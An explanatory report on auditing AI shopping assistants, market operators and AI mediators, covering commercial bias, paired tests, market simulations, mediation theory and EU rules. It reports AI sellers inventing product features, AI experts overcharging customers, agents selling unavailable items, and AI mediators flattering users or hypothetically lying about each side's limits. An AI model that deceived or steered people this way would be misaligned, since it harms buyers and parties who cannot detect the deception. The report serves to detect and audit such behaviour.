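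A company can also train its model on purchases or on time spent in the app. The model may then favour whatever sells, even though an auditor would find no instruction to do so. Proving which model ran would not reveal the bias either. The bias may also be in the questions a shopping agent asks rather than in its answers, which *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines. Suppose an assistant asks Ana whether she wants free cancellation, but only when a partner hotel offers it. She ends up at the partner hotel even though everything the assistant tells her is true.

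Competition can produce the same result without anyone intending it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had AI sellers write product listings and checked every feature they added against the product's record. When the sellers were under pressure to win sales, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even though they had been told to be honest. Given two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features, AI buyers chose the second at least 80% of the time. A company that trained its selling agent on sales to such buyers would reward it for inventing features.

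### Sponsored answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. The tests covered the free version and the cheap Go subscription, and OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the answers. Perplexity dropped its ad tests early in the year for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic announced in February that Claude would stay ad-free. A label lets users recognize an ad, but it doesn't show whether the advertiser's money affected the answer above it.

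Models tend to recommend sponsored products when their instructions favour the sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price of the alternative after only a gentle nudge. The paper repeats the test on ten open models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials of each, and finds a similar result. The most effective user prompt it tested, about thirty tokens long, asks for a table. This prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open models and to zero in the two OpenAI models.

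The table presumably works because it shows both prices to the user, or to the model itself. It can't help if the cheaper flight never reached the model, and an operator determined to sell could write firmer instructions than those in the experiment.

It is less clear how much harm sponsorship does. *Selective Elicitation* summarizes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose randomly sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books were only placed prominently in search results. But when participants could trade the book for a dollar, those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot weren't significantly less likely to keep it. Either the books were good enough, or people don't notice that they have been steered. Either way, customer satisfaction is a poor test of whether an assistant is biased.

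### What the French authority found

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined the AI agent sector in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, which is advisory and accuses nobody of breaking the law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. In its summary, *AI agents*, the authority warns that agents could discriminate between shops or favour their developers' own services, and that advertising and partnerships could influence answers. Developers also decide how many sources and offers users see. Shops get less than 5% of their traffic from AI agents today, but the authority thinks the share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030.

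The authority also ran an experiment in late May, described by PPC Land. It asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 questions about buying something and 200 follow-up questions about completing the purchase, and logged which websites each agent visited and which it cited. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the first set of questions but cited it in 1.0% of its answers. For Wikipedia, the figures were 32.0% and 3.5%. Gemini's text contained no citations, and its sources appeared only in accompanying data that an ordinary user wouldn't see.

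Because of these gaps, users can't work out from the citations what shaped a recommendation. The gaps aren't evidence of favouritism, since an agent may read a page and find nothing worth citing. The authority calls the results illustrative and not statistically significant. It also used developers' programming interfaces, so the experiment might not pick up ads or instructions that exist only in the consumer apps.

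The most relevant of the authority's six recommendations here is that competition authorities should watch the parameters that determine how agents select, rank and recommend services. It would rather make full use of existing law than add new rules. It also wants users to be able to switch agents without losing their data, which would make it easier to leave an agent they no longer trust.

### Testing an assistant with paired requests

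A paired test sends an assistant two requests that differ in one respect, such as the brand, the owner or the commission. Suppose Ana suspects that her travel assistant favours a hotel chain. She describes two similar hotels, one at 120 and one at 140, and asks which to book. In half the runs the more expensive hotel belongs to the chain, and in the other half the cheaper one does. Because the hotels differ in price but not in quality, the cheaper one is the right answer, and the result doesn't depend on taste.

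She should also shuffle the order of the hotels. *LLM Biases* (2026) notes that AI recommenders are known to favour options because of their position in a list or their popularity. Without shuffling, she could mistake the effect of position for commercial bias. Each run needs a new conversation, with stored memories switched off unless she wants to test their effect.

One pair of answers proves little because a model's output is partly random. If the assistant picks the more expensive hotel about half the time, Ana needs roughly 95 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference, and about 390 to detect a 10-point one. A consumer group or a rival chain can easily afford this, but a single traveller probably wouldn't bother.

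If the assistant does prefer the chain, the reason may be innocent. Well-known chains may handle complaints better, or the model's training data may include more about them. Ana can send the same pairs directly to the underlying model, without the travel company's instructions. If the preference disappears, the company's instructions or software probably introduced it. If it remains, it probably came from training, which may or may not have had a commercial purpose. This comparison assumes that the company uses the model it names.

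Paid placement can affect which hotels an agent finds, and pasting in offers skips that step, so Ana also needs to run ordinary searches and record which hotels come up. She can then give another company's agent the same dates and budget and compare the results. If the second agent finds a cheaper hotel that meets all her conditions, she has a specific result to ask about. Agreement between the agents is weaker evidence, because both may use the same sources or have deals with the same chains. Three companies hold most of the market, so an independent agent may be hard to find.

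Commissions are harder to vary because users can't see them. But a hotel chain that sells through the assistant can raise the commission on a random half of its hotels and check whether the assistant recommends those more often. An auditor with access to the system can change the commission figure directly and keep everything else the same.

All of these checks need repeating after every model update, because training can introduce new preferences. Instructions and advertising deals can change between updates, so some checks should run continuously. It helps to use one fixed set of requests, for comparison over time, and another that changes, so that the operator can't tune the assistant to pass. The requests should look like ordinary shopping and come from ordinary accounts.

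A paired test that swaps names, like the brand swap on Amazon's listings, can miss a preference that works through something other than the name. For example, an agent might rank hotels with late checkout higher, which happens to benefit partner hotels.

### An expert the customer cannot judge

An AI agent that makes recommendations has the same advantage as a mechanic or a doctor. Customers rely on the expert to tell them what they need, and often can't know even afterwards whether the expert was honest. Economists call such services credence goods. Erlei (2025) tested what happens when AI agents provide them in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*.

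Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and doesn't know which it is. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. Experts first post a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. Each customer then either chooses an expert or stays away, and those who stay away receive 1.6. The expert learns what the problem is, treats it and sends the bill. It can cheat by giving a treatment that is too weak, giving one that is stronger than necessary, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

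Erlei compared three sets of rules:

- With no rule, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, p. The customer then earns 5 − p on average and should stay away unless p is 3 or less.
- If customers can verify the treatment, the expert has to charge the matching price. Prices of 3 and 7 leave it a profit of 1 either way, so it has no reason to choose the wrong treatment, and customers earn 5 on average.
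- Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem but may still charge the higher price for a small one. In theory competition brings that price down to 5, and customers again earn 5.

Erlei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, for both sides of the AI markets, and ran 40 simulations for each combination of rules and objectives. Without liability, no AI customer approached an AI expert, whether the experts had no stated objective or were told to maximize their own income, to be fair, or to maximize the two sides' combined income. Prices were too high, and customers assumed that the experts would cheat. The customers were usually right about the selfish experts and those with no stated objective. With liability, every customer took part.

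The table shows each market's income as a share of the maximum possible. The AI experts that served human customers had instructions to maximize their own income.

| Market | No rule | Verifiable treatment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, AI customers | no trades | no trades | 1.00 |
| Human experts, human customers | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| AI experts, human customers | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

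Human experts did better without rules because most were honest. Only 15% to 20% overcharged, although nobody could punish them for it. The AI experts left customers with less than the human experts did and earned more themselves, which would give their owners a strong reason to use them.

In the last experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. With no market rule, efficiency rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when customers could see the chosen objective. The share of customers who went to a selfish AI expert fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who chose one that maximized combined income rose from 20% to 58%. Disclosure didn't help when every AI expert had to be selfish, because customers had nothing better to choose and more of them stayed away.

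This is the paper's most encouraging result, but the customers could believe what they read because the experimenters guaranteed it. Real experts would have to prove their claims, and they would have a reason to lie. Without a market rule, experts earned most when all the AIs were selfish and customers didn't know it (1.9 each, compared with 1.5 when experts chose and disclosed an objective). A disclosed instruction also leaves out anything the model learned in training.

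An objective that sounds benevolent can still cost the customer money. Under liability, the AI experts that maximized the combined income of expert and customer overcharged 92% of the time, because an overcharge moves money from the customer to the expert without changing the total. Someone who wants protection from overcharging has to ask for an objective that includes it.

### Newer models trade more and still cheat

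In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the AI-only markets with GPT-5.1. In single-round markets without rules, customers again stayed away, except from experts that maximized combined income and charged very little. When customers could verify treatments, all of them went to experts that had no stated objective and charged 4 and 7. Those experts earned more from the cheap treatment and always planned to give it, so customers could expect to earn only 1, compared with 1.6 for staying away. Selfish experts posted 5 and 9, which gave them no reason to cheat on the treatment, but they attracted no customers. The AI customers considered how high the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the experts.

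Over 16 rounds, competition brought prices down and nearly all customers took part, but experts that were selfish or had no stated objective kept cheating. Letting customers recognize an expert from earlier rounds raised total income over the 16 rounds from $234 to $322 when experts had no stated objective, but cut customers' total income from $160 to $55 when experts were selfish. Those customers could have had $102 by never taking part. An agent that shops for somebody therefore needs testing too, since it may keep returning to a seller that cheats it.

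### Which marketplace rules reduced deception

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop called TruthMarketTwin, in which GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods of high or low quality. Only the seller knew the quality before a sale. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller 4, while passing off low quality as high earned the seller 6 and cost the buyer 4. When ratings were the only safeguard, buyers bought an average of 45.8 misdescribed goods per run.

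The researchers then let sellers attach a warrant, a deposit of 8 that the seller forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges the description. A challenge costs the buyer 1. A seller caught cheating now loses 2, and honesty earns more on a warranted item if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false descriptions. Misdescribed sales fell to 14.0 per run, and both buyers and sellers did better. After messages about a price war, warrants had little effect: there were 8.0 misdescribed sales with them and 9.8 with ratings alone. This is surprising because the platform fixed all prices and the messages changed no payoff. Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

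A warrant works only if the buyer can eventually prove what the quality was. Yang and colleagues considered a platform that sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. In their scheme, a seller with reputation r (between 0 and 1) and complaint rate D loses reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall severity, τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, and λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, whose buyers check less. With the paper's values, τ is 7.5% and λ about 3.6. An honest seller who draws mistaken complaints from 5% of buyers loses nothing, and in the simulations honest sellers kept all their sales. Under penalties that forgave no complaints, they lost between 4% and 11%.

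The penalty alone hardly changed what the AI sellers wrote, though it reduced how much the dishonest ones sold. Sellers made fewer false claims only when a fall in their rating also added a note to their instructions telling them to reconsider what they had changed. When the note stayed in memory, the share of false claims fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The rule therefore depends on the seller's agent connecting lost sales with its own conduct. A platform can add such a note to agents it hosts, but it can't force one on agents that sellers bring themselves.

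Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a simulated second-hand market. They let 100 agents trade for 30 days, copied the market, and ran each copy for another week with a different model or different instructions for 20 of the agents. The ordinary instructions told agents to describe goods truthfully, but 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals still went through when the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. Instructions to exploit other traders raised this share to 33.4% on average and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5. Deadlines alone raised the number of attempts to promise one item to several buyers from 71 to 107.

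The platform's own figures showed little of this. It counted 86% of deals as completed under ordinary instructions and 83% under instructions to exploit others. Inspection made a larger difference. Dishonest instructions raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent. If every buyer who inspected a bad or missing item had refused it, the averages would have been $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under dishonest ones, assuming that inspection always reveals the problem. A still simpler rule would reserve an item as soon as the seller accepts an offer, which the simulated platform deliberately didn't do.

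### When the AI runs the market

In all these studies, AI agents traded in a market while fixed software or the experimenters enforced its rules. The studies measured how well the agents traded, as did Anthropic's Project Deal, the closest real-world test that Wang and colleagues mention, in which agents traded real goods for their users. None of these tests directly measured whether an AI operator would follow its own rules.

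Ratings, complaints and warrants should work less well against an operator than against a seller, because they need someone who can recognize the harm. A buyer who receives a broken phone can complain, but when the operator charges Ana 9, she never learns that Ben bid 5. Erlei's experts are a closer match, because their customers couldn't detect an overcharge either. It would be unwise to assume that an AI operator told to maximize revenue will be more honest than those experts were.

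An AI operator is easier to test than an AI expert in one way, because the correct result of an auction can be calculated. A tester can give the operator bids of 10 and 5, tell it to run a second-price auction, and use ordinary code to check that the winner pays 5. The tester can then swap the bidders' names, make one of them an affiliate, or promise the operator a commission, and see whether the result changes. If 300 varied runs produce no breach, the breach rate in situations like those is probably below 1%. Better still, ordinary code can set the winner and the price in the real auction, leaving the AI only the tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether goods match their description. Testers could then focus their paired tests on those decisions.

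Testing a fresh copy may not be enough, because agents with memory change as they work. The AI sellers with a lasting note in memory behaved differently from identical models without one, and an operator that has run a market for a year will have accumulated far more. An auditor could apply Wang and colleagues' method here by copying the operator together with its memory and current market, then running the copies with different names, owners and commissions while the original keeps trading.

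## Checking an AI that mediates a negotiation

When an AI runs an auction, a tester can calculate the right price and compare it with the price charged, but a negotiation has no right price. A mediator hears both sides, often in private, and proposes terms it has no power to impose. It normally promises to be neutral and to keep secrets, but it could favor one side and use its promise of secrecy to conceal this.

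### A lie that pleases both sides

Suppose Ben would sell his van for as little as 60 and Ana would pay up to 100, so a sale creates a gain of 40 for them to divide. If they bargain directly, each has a reason to hide their limit, and they may hold out until the sale falls through. But if each tells a mediator their limit in confidence, the mediator can confirm that a deal is possible and suggest a price without revealing either limit.

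An even-handed mediator might propose 80. One that favours Ben might falsely tell Ana that he won't go below 90, and propose 92. Ana accepts because she would rather pay 92 than lose the van. An honest mediator could have told her the same thing, because some sellers really do have a limit of 90. Ben has no reason to ask how he got such an excellent price.

Ana may even be pleased, because she thinks she got 8 out of a total gain of 10, when the total was actually 40. At any given price, the more the mediator exaggerates Ben's limit, the better her bargain looks.

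The middleman who secretly added a markup to earn more than his commission could be caught if buyer and seller compared prices. Comparing prices wouldn't expose the lie here, because Ana and Ben both know that the price was 92. Ana would need Ben to admit that he would have taken 60. Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from seeing the mediation. For *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues used 330 real disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court, but they had to simulate the mediation because the court had removed it to protect privacy.

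A mediator can also favour Ben without saying anything false. It can pass on his arguments in full and shorten hers, or tell her that it would be surprised if he took 80.

### When to believe a mediator

Roger Myerson, whose formula links win rates to payments in auctions, also developed a theory of mediation. In it, the mediator follows a fixed rule that everyone knows in advance. Each side reports privately to the mediator, who uses the rule, sometimes with a random draw, to turn the reports into a proposal. Under a good rule, honest reporting is each side's best choice.

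Such a rule may have to let some deals fail even though they would benefit both sides. Suppose everyone knows that Ana would pay 100, while the lowest price Ben would accept is either 60 or 90. If the mediator always proposes the midpoint, Ben gets 80 by reporting 60 and 95 by reporting 90, so he always reports 90. To stop this, the mediator can make a proposal only with probability q when he reports 90. If his limit is really 60, he then gains 20 by reporting it honestly and 35q on average by reporting 90, so honesty is his best choice only if q is at most 4/7. A fixed price of 90 would avoid the failed deals, but it would give Ben three quarters of the total gain whenever his limit was 60.

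The mediator then has to keep to the rule. When Ben reports 90 and the draw comes out against a proposal, the mediator knows that both sides would accept 95. If it earns a fee for each deal, it has an incentive to propose 95 anyway, and neither side could tell, because an honest draw might have allowed it. Once sellers learn that the mediator proposes a deal whatever the draw, they will all report 90. Cryptographic proofs could show that a program followed a rule like this, but not that a language model did if it improvises its proposals, because it then has no fixed rule to check.

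*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) considers mediators who are free to say anything. A mediator who only wants an agreement has a reason to tell each side that the other is stubborn, because both will then ask for less. The parties should therefore ignore such warnings. A mediator who partly shares one side's interests would tell that side when it could safely ask for more, so the side can believe this mediator's advice to ask for less.

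Suppose Ana is about to make a final offer of either 60 or 90, and the mediator has a hint that Ben's limit is 60, which is right 80% of the time. Offering 60 would earn her 32 on average, while offering 90 would earn her 10 for certain. A mediator whose only goal is to close the deal will still tell her that Ben's limit is 90, because he is sure to accept that offer. Now suppose the mediator gets 10 for a deal and also values each unit of Ana's gain at m. Honesty is then worth 8 + 32m to it and lying is worth 10 + 10m, so it tells the truth if m is at least 1/11, which is only a slight bias towards Ana.

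Kydd's 2002 working paper illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but they didn't believe him, and Kydd argues this was because the United States leaned towards Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept terms over Kosovo, partly by warning of a NATO invasion. Russia was close to Serbia, so its warning was credible. But NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months, so it is hard to know how much Russia's sympathies mattered.

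In the model, bias is also useful only up to a point. A mediator that is too partial will urge its favoured side to demand more than that side would choose with the same information. The other side may still accept a mediator that leans against it, because refusing can look like an attempt to hide weakness. Believing the mediator doesn't always help the two sides. If Ana was going to offer 90 anyway, an honest hint that Ben might take 60 will sometimes lose them the deal by prompting her to offer less.

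Other research gives further reasons to believe a mediator. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* concludes that a mediator trying to persuade two parties that they can trust each other fails if it is biased towards one side or wants only cooperation. A mediator with a moderate position of its own can succeed, and wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues that mediators from democracies are more credible because the press is more likely to expose their deceptions. Carnevale and Choi's *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* cites laboratory evidence that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially if it acts even-handedly.

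Reputation and the risk of exposure deter lying only if somebody eventually discovers the lie. Argentina found out within weeks that Britain would fight, but Ana may never know what Ben would have accepted.

### What an AI mediator might want

An AI rewarded for closing deals has the motive to lie that Kydd warned about. It might tell Ana that Ben won't take less than 78, and tell Ben that Ana won't pay more than 82. The price would probably be fair even though both statements were false.

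An AI mediator rewarded for user satisfaction has a reason to make each side believe it did well. Suppose Ana will pay up to 100 for something Ben would sell for as little as 60. The mediator could tell Ana that Ben won't go below 90, and tell Ben that Ana won't go above 95. If they settle at 92, Ana thinks she gained 8 out of a possible 10, and Ben thinks he gained 32 out of a possible 35. Both would give the mediator a high rating.

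Repeat clients can also bias a mediator. Suppose an online shop sends a mediation service a thousand customer complaints a year, while each customer uses it once. The shop decides whether to renew the contract, so a service that learns from renewals will learn to favour the shop. Customers who know that the shop pays for the service can be sceptical of what the mediator tells them about the shop's limits, but others may believe it.

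In Kydd's model, both sides know exactly what the mediator wants. The parties may not know which outcomes an AI mediator favors, and a hidden bias gives them no reason to believe what the AI tells them, so his argument is not a case for biased AI mediators.

Kydd also points out that the parties have as much reason to bluff to a mediator as to each other, so the mediator's most useful information often comes from elsewhere. A human mediator might ask other people, while an AI that belongs to a marketplace might look up how quickly Ben cut his price on his last three vans, information he never agreed to disclose.

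### What the experiments measured

AI mediators have done well in experiments, but mostly on measures other than impartiality. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a heated dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. One group had an AI mediator that used two GPT-5 models, another had an untrained human mediator recruited online, and a third had no mediator.

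| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Chances to speak used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |

The differences in agreement could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the AI calmed people is stronger. After its messages, the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant fall in the other groups. A language model scored the emotions, and its scores for anger agreed moderately well with human raters' scores. When the two sides cared about different things, and so had more to gain from trade-offs, the AI seemed to help them find more joint gains than the human mediators did, though that result was borderline.

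The experiment made the mediator's job easier by showing it both parties' priorities, so neither party had to decide whether to confide in it. The human mediators received a bonus only if the parties agreed, which gave them a reason to press for any deal. Hale and Gratch did not measure impartiality, so a mediator that added 20 points to the total and steered all of them to the seller would have looked successful.

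In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues showed 106 people a dispute with one message from GPT-4 and one from an untrained human mediator, without saying which was which. Of the 106, 71 judged the AI's message more likely to resolve the dispute, and 35 chose the human's. The researchers then recorded 98 disputes with untrained human mediators and found that outcomes were better when the mediator behaved more as an AI model would have. That doesn't show that the model would have achieved those outcomes itself.

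Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied the stage before a negotiation, when a mediator talks to each party alone. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with fictional flatmates over chores, noise and guests by talking to either an AI or a professional mediator for eight to ten minutes. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. No negotiation followed, so the students had no outcome by which to judge whether the mediator deserved their trust.

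The AI worked out what the students wanted more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. This skill helps an honest mediator find good trade-offs, but it would also help a biased one find Ana's limit. The AI also flattered people, affirming what they said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the professionals' rate. Afterward, its students gave slightly more importance to their own demands, while the professionals' students became more flexible. In a second study, new instructions cut the AI's rate of affirmation to 16.8%.

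Satisfaction is also hard to measure. Chen and colleagues scored it separately from acceptance because people may accept a settlement they dislike. In the 2025 version of their paper, legal experts rated the parties' satisfaction from the same 50 cases and agreed only weakly with one another, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge agreed with the experts' majority about as weakly.

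Legal experts also compared simulated mediations with human ones in 20 disputes. The simulated mediator stated its neutrality better than the human in five disputes and worse in none. The experts preferred the human's awareness of fairness in five disputes and the simulation's in two. These numbers are too small to rank the mediators, but they are a reminder that declaring neutrality is easy.

### Measuring bias directly

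To measure bias, researchers have to change who the parties are and keep everything else the same. Heierli and de Spindler (2026) did this with salary emails in *The Same Email, Signed Differently*. Three AI models each judged their own emails twice, once signed with a woman's name and once with a man's. Across 1,441 pairs, the average scores for professionalism, warmth and the salary request changed by at most 0.024 on a seven-point scale. But the recommendation on whether to proceed with the candidate changed in 16.3% of pairs, ranging from 2.9% for Gemini to 24.1% for GPT.

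In 225 pairs, all three scores differed by at least three points. The woman's version did worse in 126 of them and better in 99. If neither name had an advantage, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence of bias against women is weak. But the judgements were clearly unstable. Some would probably have changed if the model had scored the same email again, so a test of a mediator should also include reruns with nothing swapped.

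The order in which a mediator hears prices may affect it as much as who proposes them. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), a consultancy study, draws on 350,000 price recommendations from two AI models. The study varied the price that the user suggested, its supposed source, and whether the model heard it before or after committing to its own figure. The models discounted implausible suggestions, but the study calls their independence "surprisingly fragile". A mediator with the same weakness would favour whoever named a price first, even if nobody had designed it to.

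### Swapping the parties and rerunning the case

An auditor who suspects the mediator in the van sale of bias can swap the roles, making Ben the buyer and Ana the seller, while keeping the two limits at 60 and 100. Different kinds of bias then produce different prices.

| The mediator favours | Price when Ben sells | Price when Ben buys |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 80 | 80 |
| Ben | 92 | 68 |
| whoever is selling | 92 | 92 |

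The auditor should also vary who speaks first and rewrite both sides' messages in a common style, in case the mediator is responding to Ben's fluent English rather than his name. If proposals typically vary by about 10 from run to run, roughly 100 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.

A replayed negotiation is realistic only until the mediator says something it didn't say in the original, because the real parties never answered that message. After that, the auditor has to either use AI stand-ins for the parties or compare only the first proposals. As with an AI that runs a market, the auditor should copy the mediator with its memory, including its client records.

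Replaying real cases reduces confidentiality considerably, because someone must keep a record of everything both sides said in private. The operator could run the replays on its own machines and give the auditor only the prices, but the auditor would then have to trust the operator to run them properly. Invented cases expose no secrets, so they are better for routine tests, with real cases kept for complaints.

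### Opening the limits afterwards

Ana and Ben could each seal their limit in a cryptographic envelope before talking to the mediator. After the sale, an auditor could open both envelopes and find that Ben's limit was 60, even though the mediator had told Ana it was 90.

That doesn't yet prove the mediator lied, because Ben may have sealed 60 and told the mediator 90, or changed his mind when another buyer called. The auditor also needs a dated record of what Ben told the mediator, and Ben should be able to seal a new limit during the talks. If Ben sealed the same false limit he gave the mediator, the check will show no mismatch, and the mediator did nothing wrong by passing on what he said.

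Only the auditor should open the envelopes. If Ana learned that Ben would have taken 60, she could use it against him next time, and sellers who expected this would stop being candid. The auditor could report only whether the mediator's statement matched the record. Even then, if the auditor reported that the mediator had overstated Ben's limit, Ana would learn that he would have taken less than 90.

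An auditor can learn more from many cases than from one, while publishing much less. With sealed limits from a thousand disputes, it could calculate the average share of the gain that went to the shop that pays for the service. A shop that gets 80% in one case may have bargained well. If it gets 80% on average, the mediator may be favouring it, or it may be more experienced at bargaining than its customers. Swapping the parties in a sample of the cases would help the auditor distinguish between these explanations. The calculation should include failed negotiations in which the limits overlapped, because a biased mediator may let a deal collapse when the shop would get too little.

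### Recording what each side hears

A human mediator's private conversations usually leave no transcript, but an AI can keep one automatically. The transcript should give a source for everything the mediator tells one side about the other. If the mediator tells a buyer that the seller won't go below 90, the transcript should cite the seller's message or label the claim as a guess. An auditor or a simple program can then look for claims that have neither. Hints and omissions are harder to catch, so the auditor also has to check which of the seller's concessions the mediator never passed on.

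This record is the most sensitive document in the negotiation. A court might order its disclosure, a hacker might steal it, and the parties may say less if they know it exists. Encrypting the record with a key split between the operator and the auditor, and deleting it after a fixed period, would reduce the risk. But if the period is short, the record may be gone before Ana becomes suspicious.

Checking with a second mediator requires less record-keeping. The second mediator could read the same private statements and propose its own price before seeing the first mediator's. If it proposes 80 where the first proposed 92, the parties or an auditor can ask why. One difference may mean little, since two fair mediators can disagree, but if the second regularly proposes less for the shop, that is evidence of bias. Two mediators that use the same underlying model may share a bias. If they come from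 different companies, one more company learns both parties' limits. Running the second model on a machine that keeps only the proposed price would reduce that privacy risk.

A mediator with fewer tasks also leaves less to check. In a study of student project teams, *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), participants found an AI's neutrality less convincing as it moved from translating between disciplines to giving advice. An AI that only passes on messages and rewords insults has fewer ways to favour Ben than one that names a price, but it is less useful when the two sides are stuck.

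### AI in arbitration

The best-documented commercial service so far is for arbitration, in which a third party hears a dispute and imposes a decision. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Sinnott, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, says it is available only if both parties agree and the case began after 3 November 2025.

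According to Akin's *International Arbitration*, the AAA AI Arbitrator summarizes the claims and evidence, and the parties can comment on its summaries. It then assesses the merits, applies the law and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. AAA-ICDR's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) reports 20% to 25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35% in early testing.

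AI arbitration is easier to check than AI mediation. The parties can correct a summary that leaves out their best argument, and a written decision gives reasons they can examine. Bias could still enter through training. AAA-ICDR trained its system on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. If those awards favoured large contractors, the system may have learned to do the same, and a reviewer used to such awards might not notice. To test for this bias, an auditor could swap the parties' names, sizes and histories with AAA-ICDR, though swapping the roles of contractor and customer is difficult when they have different legal duties.

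The human signature helps only if the arbitrator is willing to disagree with the draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The article raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no glaring errors such as invented cases. One way is to record how often reviewers change the drafts and occasionally give them one with a deliberate mistake.

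### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, which brings duties such as keeping logs, managing risks and allowing human oversight. The list includes helping courts to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that alternative dispute resolution counts only when its outcome has legal effects for the parties.

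According to Aceris Law, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count arbitration, mediation, conciliation, ombudsmen and complaints boards as alternative dispute resolution, and require that the intended user be a dispute resolution body. The EU AI Act doesn't define such a body. Appleton (2026), in *EU AI Act High Risk Guidelines Consultation Letter*, argues that the definition should depend on what a body does. He would also classify a tool by its role in deciding the case, so that a general assistant doesn't become high-risk merely because an arbitrator could use it.

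An AI that drafts arbitration awards fits the high-risk description well. The mediator in the van sale is a harder case because, although Ana and Ben's agreement has legal effects, the mediator only suggested a price and applied no law to any facts. A marketplace that settles its own customers' complaints may also deny being a dispute resolution body. The Act could therefore put stricter duties on a system whose reasoning both parties can read than on one that talks to each of them in private.

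The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including dispute resolution, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

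Most of the rest of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. That includes the duty to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Ana would therefore learn that her mediator is a program, but not that Ben's dealership pays for it.

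## Monitors, penalties, liability and breaking up the operator

Ana can't find out whether Ben's dealership pays the mediator, but a court or regulator could order the mediation service to hand over the contract. Courts and regulators can also fine an operator, put a monitor inside it or split it up. Most of these measures make cheating riskier, but a break-up can remove the operator's reason to cheat.

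| Safeguard | Evidence available | Who pays | Speed | Effect on the operator's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule changes | What the operator writes | The operator | Before or soon after a change | Makes a false description punishable |
| Court-appointed monitor | Code, logs, staff interviews | Usually the operator | Months, once in place | Raises the chance of detection |
| Fine by an authority | Documents it can demand | Taxpayers | Years | Raises the cost of getting caught |
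| Damages suit | Documents the court makes the operator produce | The injured parties at first | Years | Raises the cost and repays victims |
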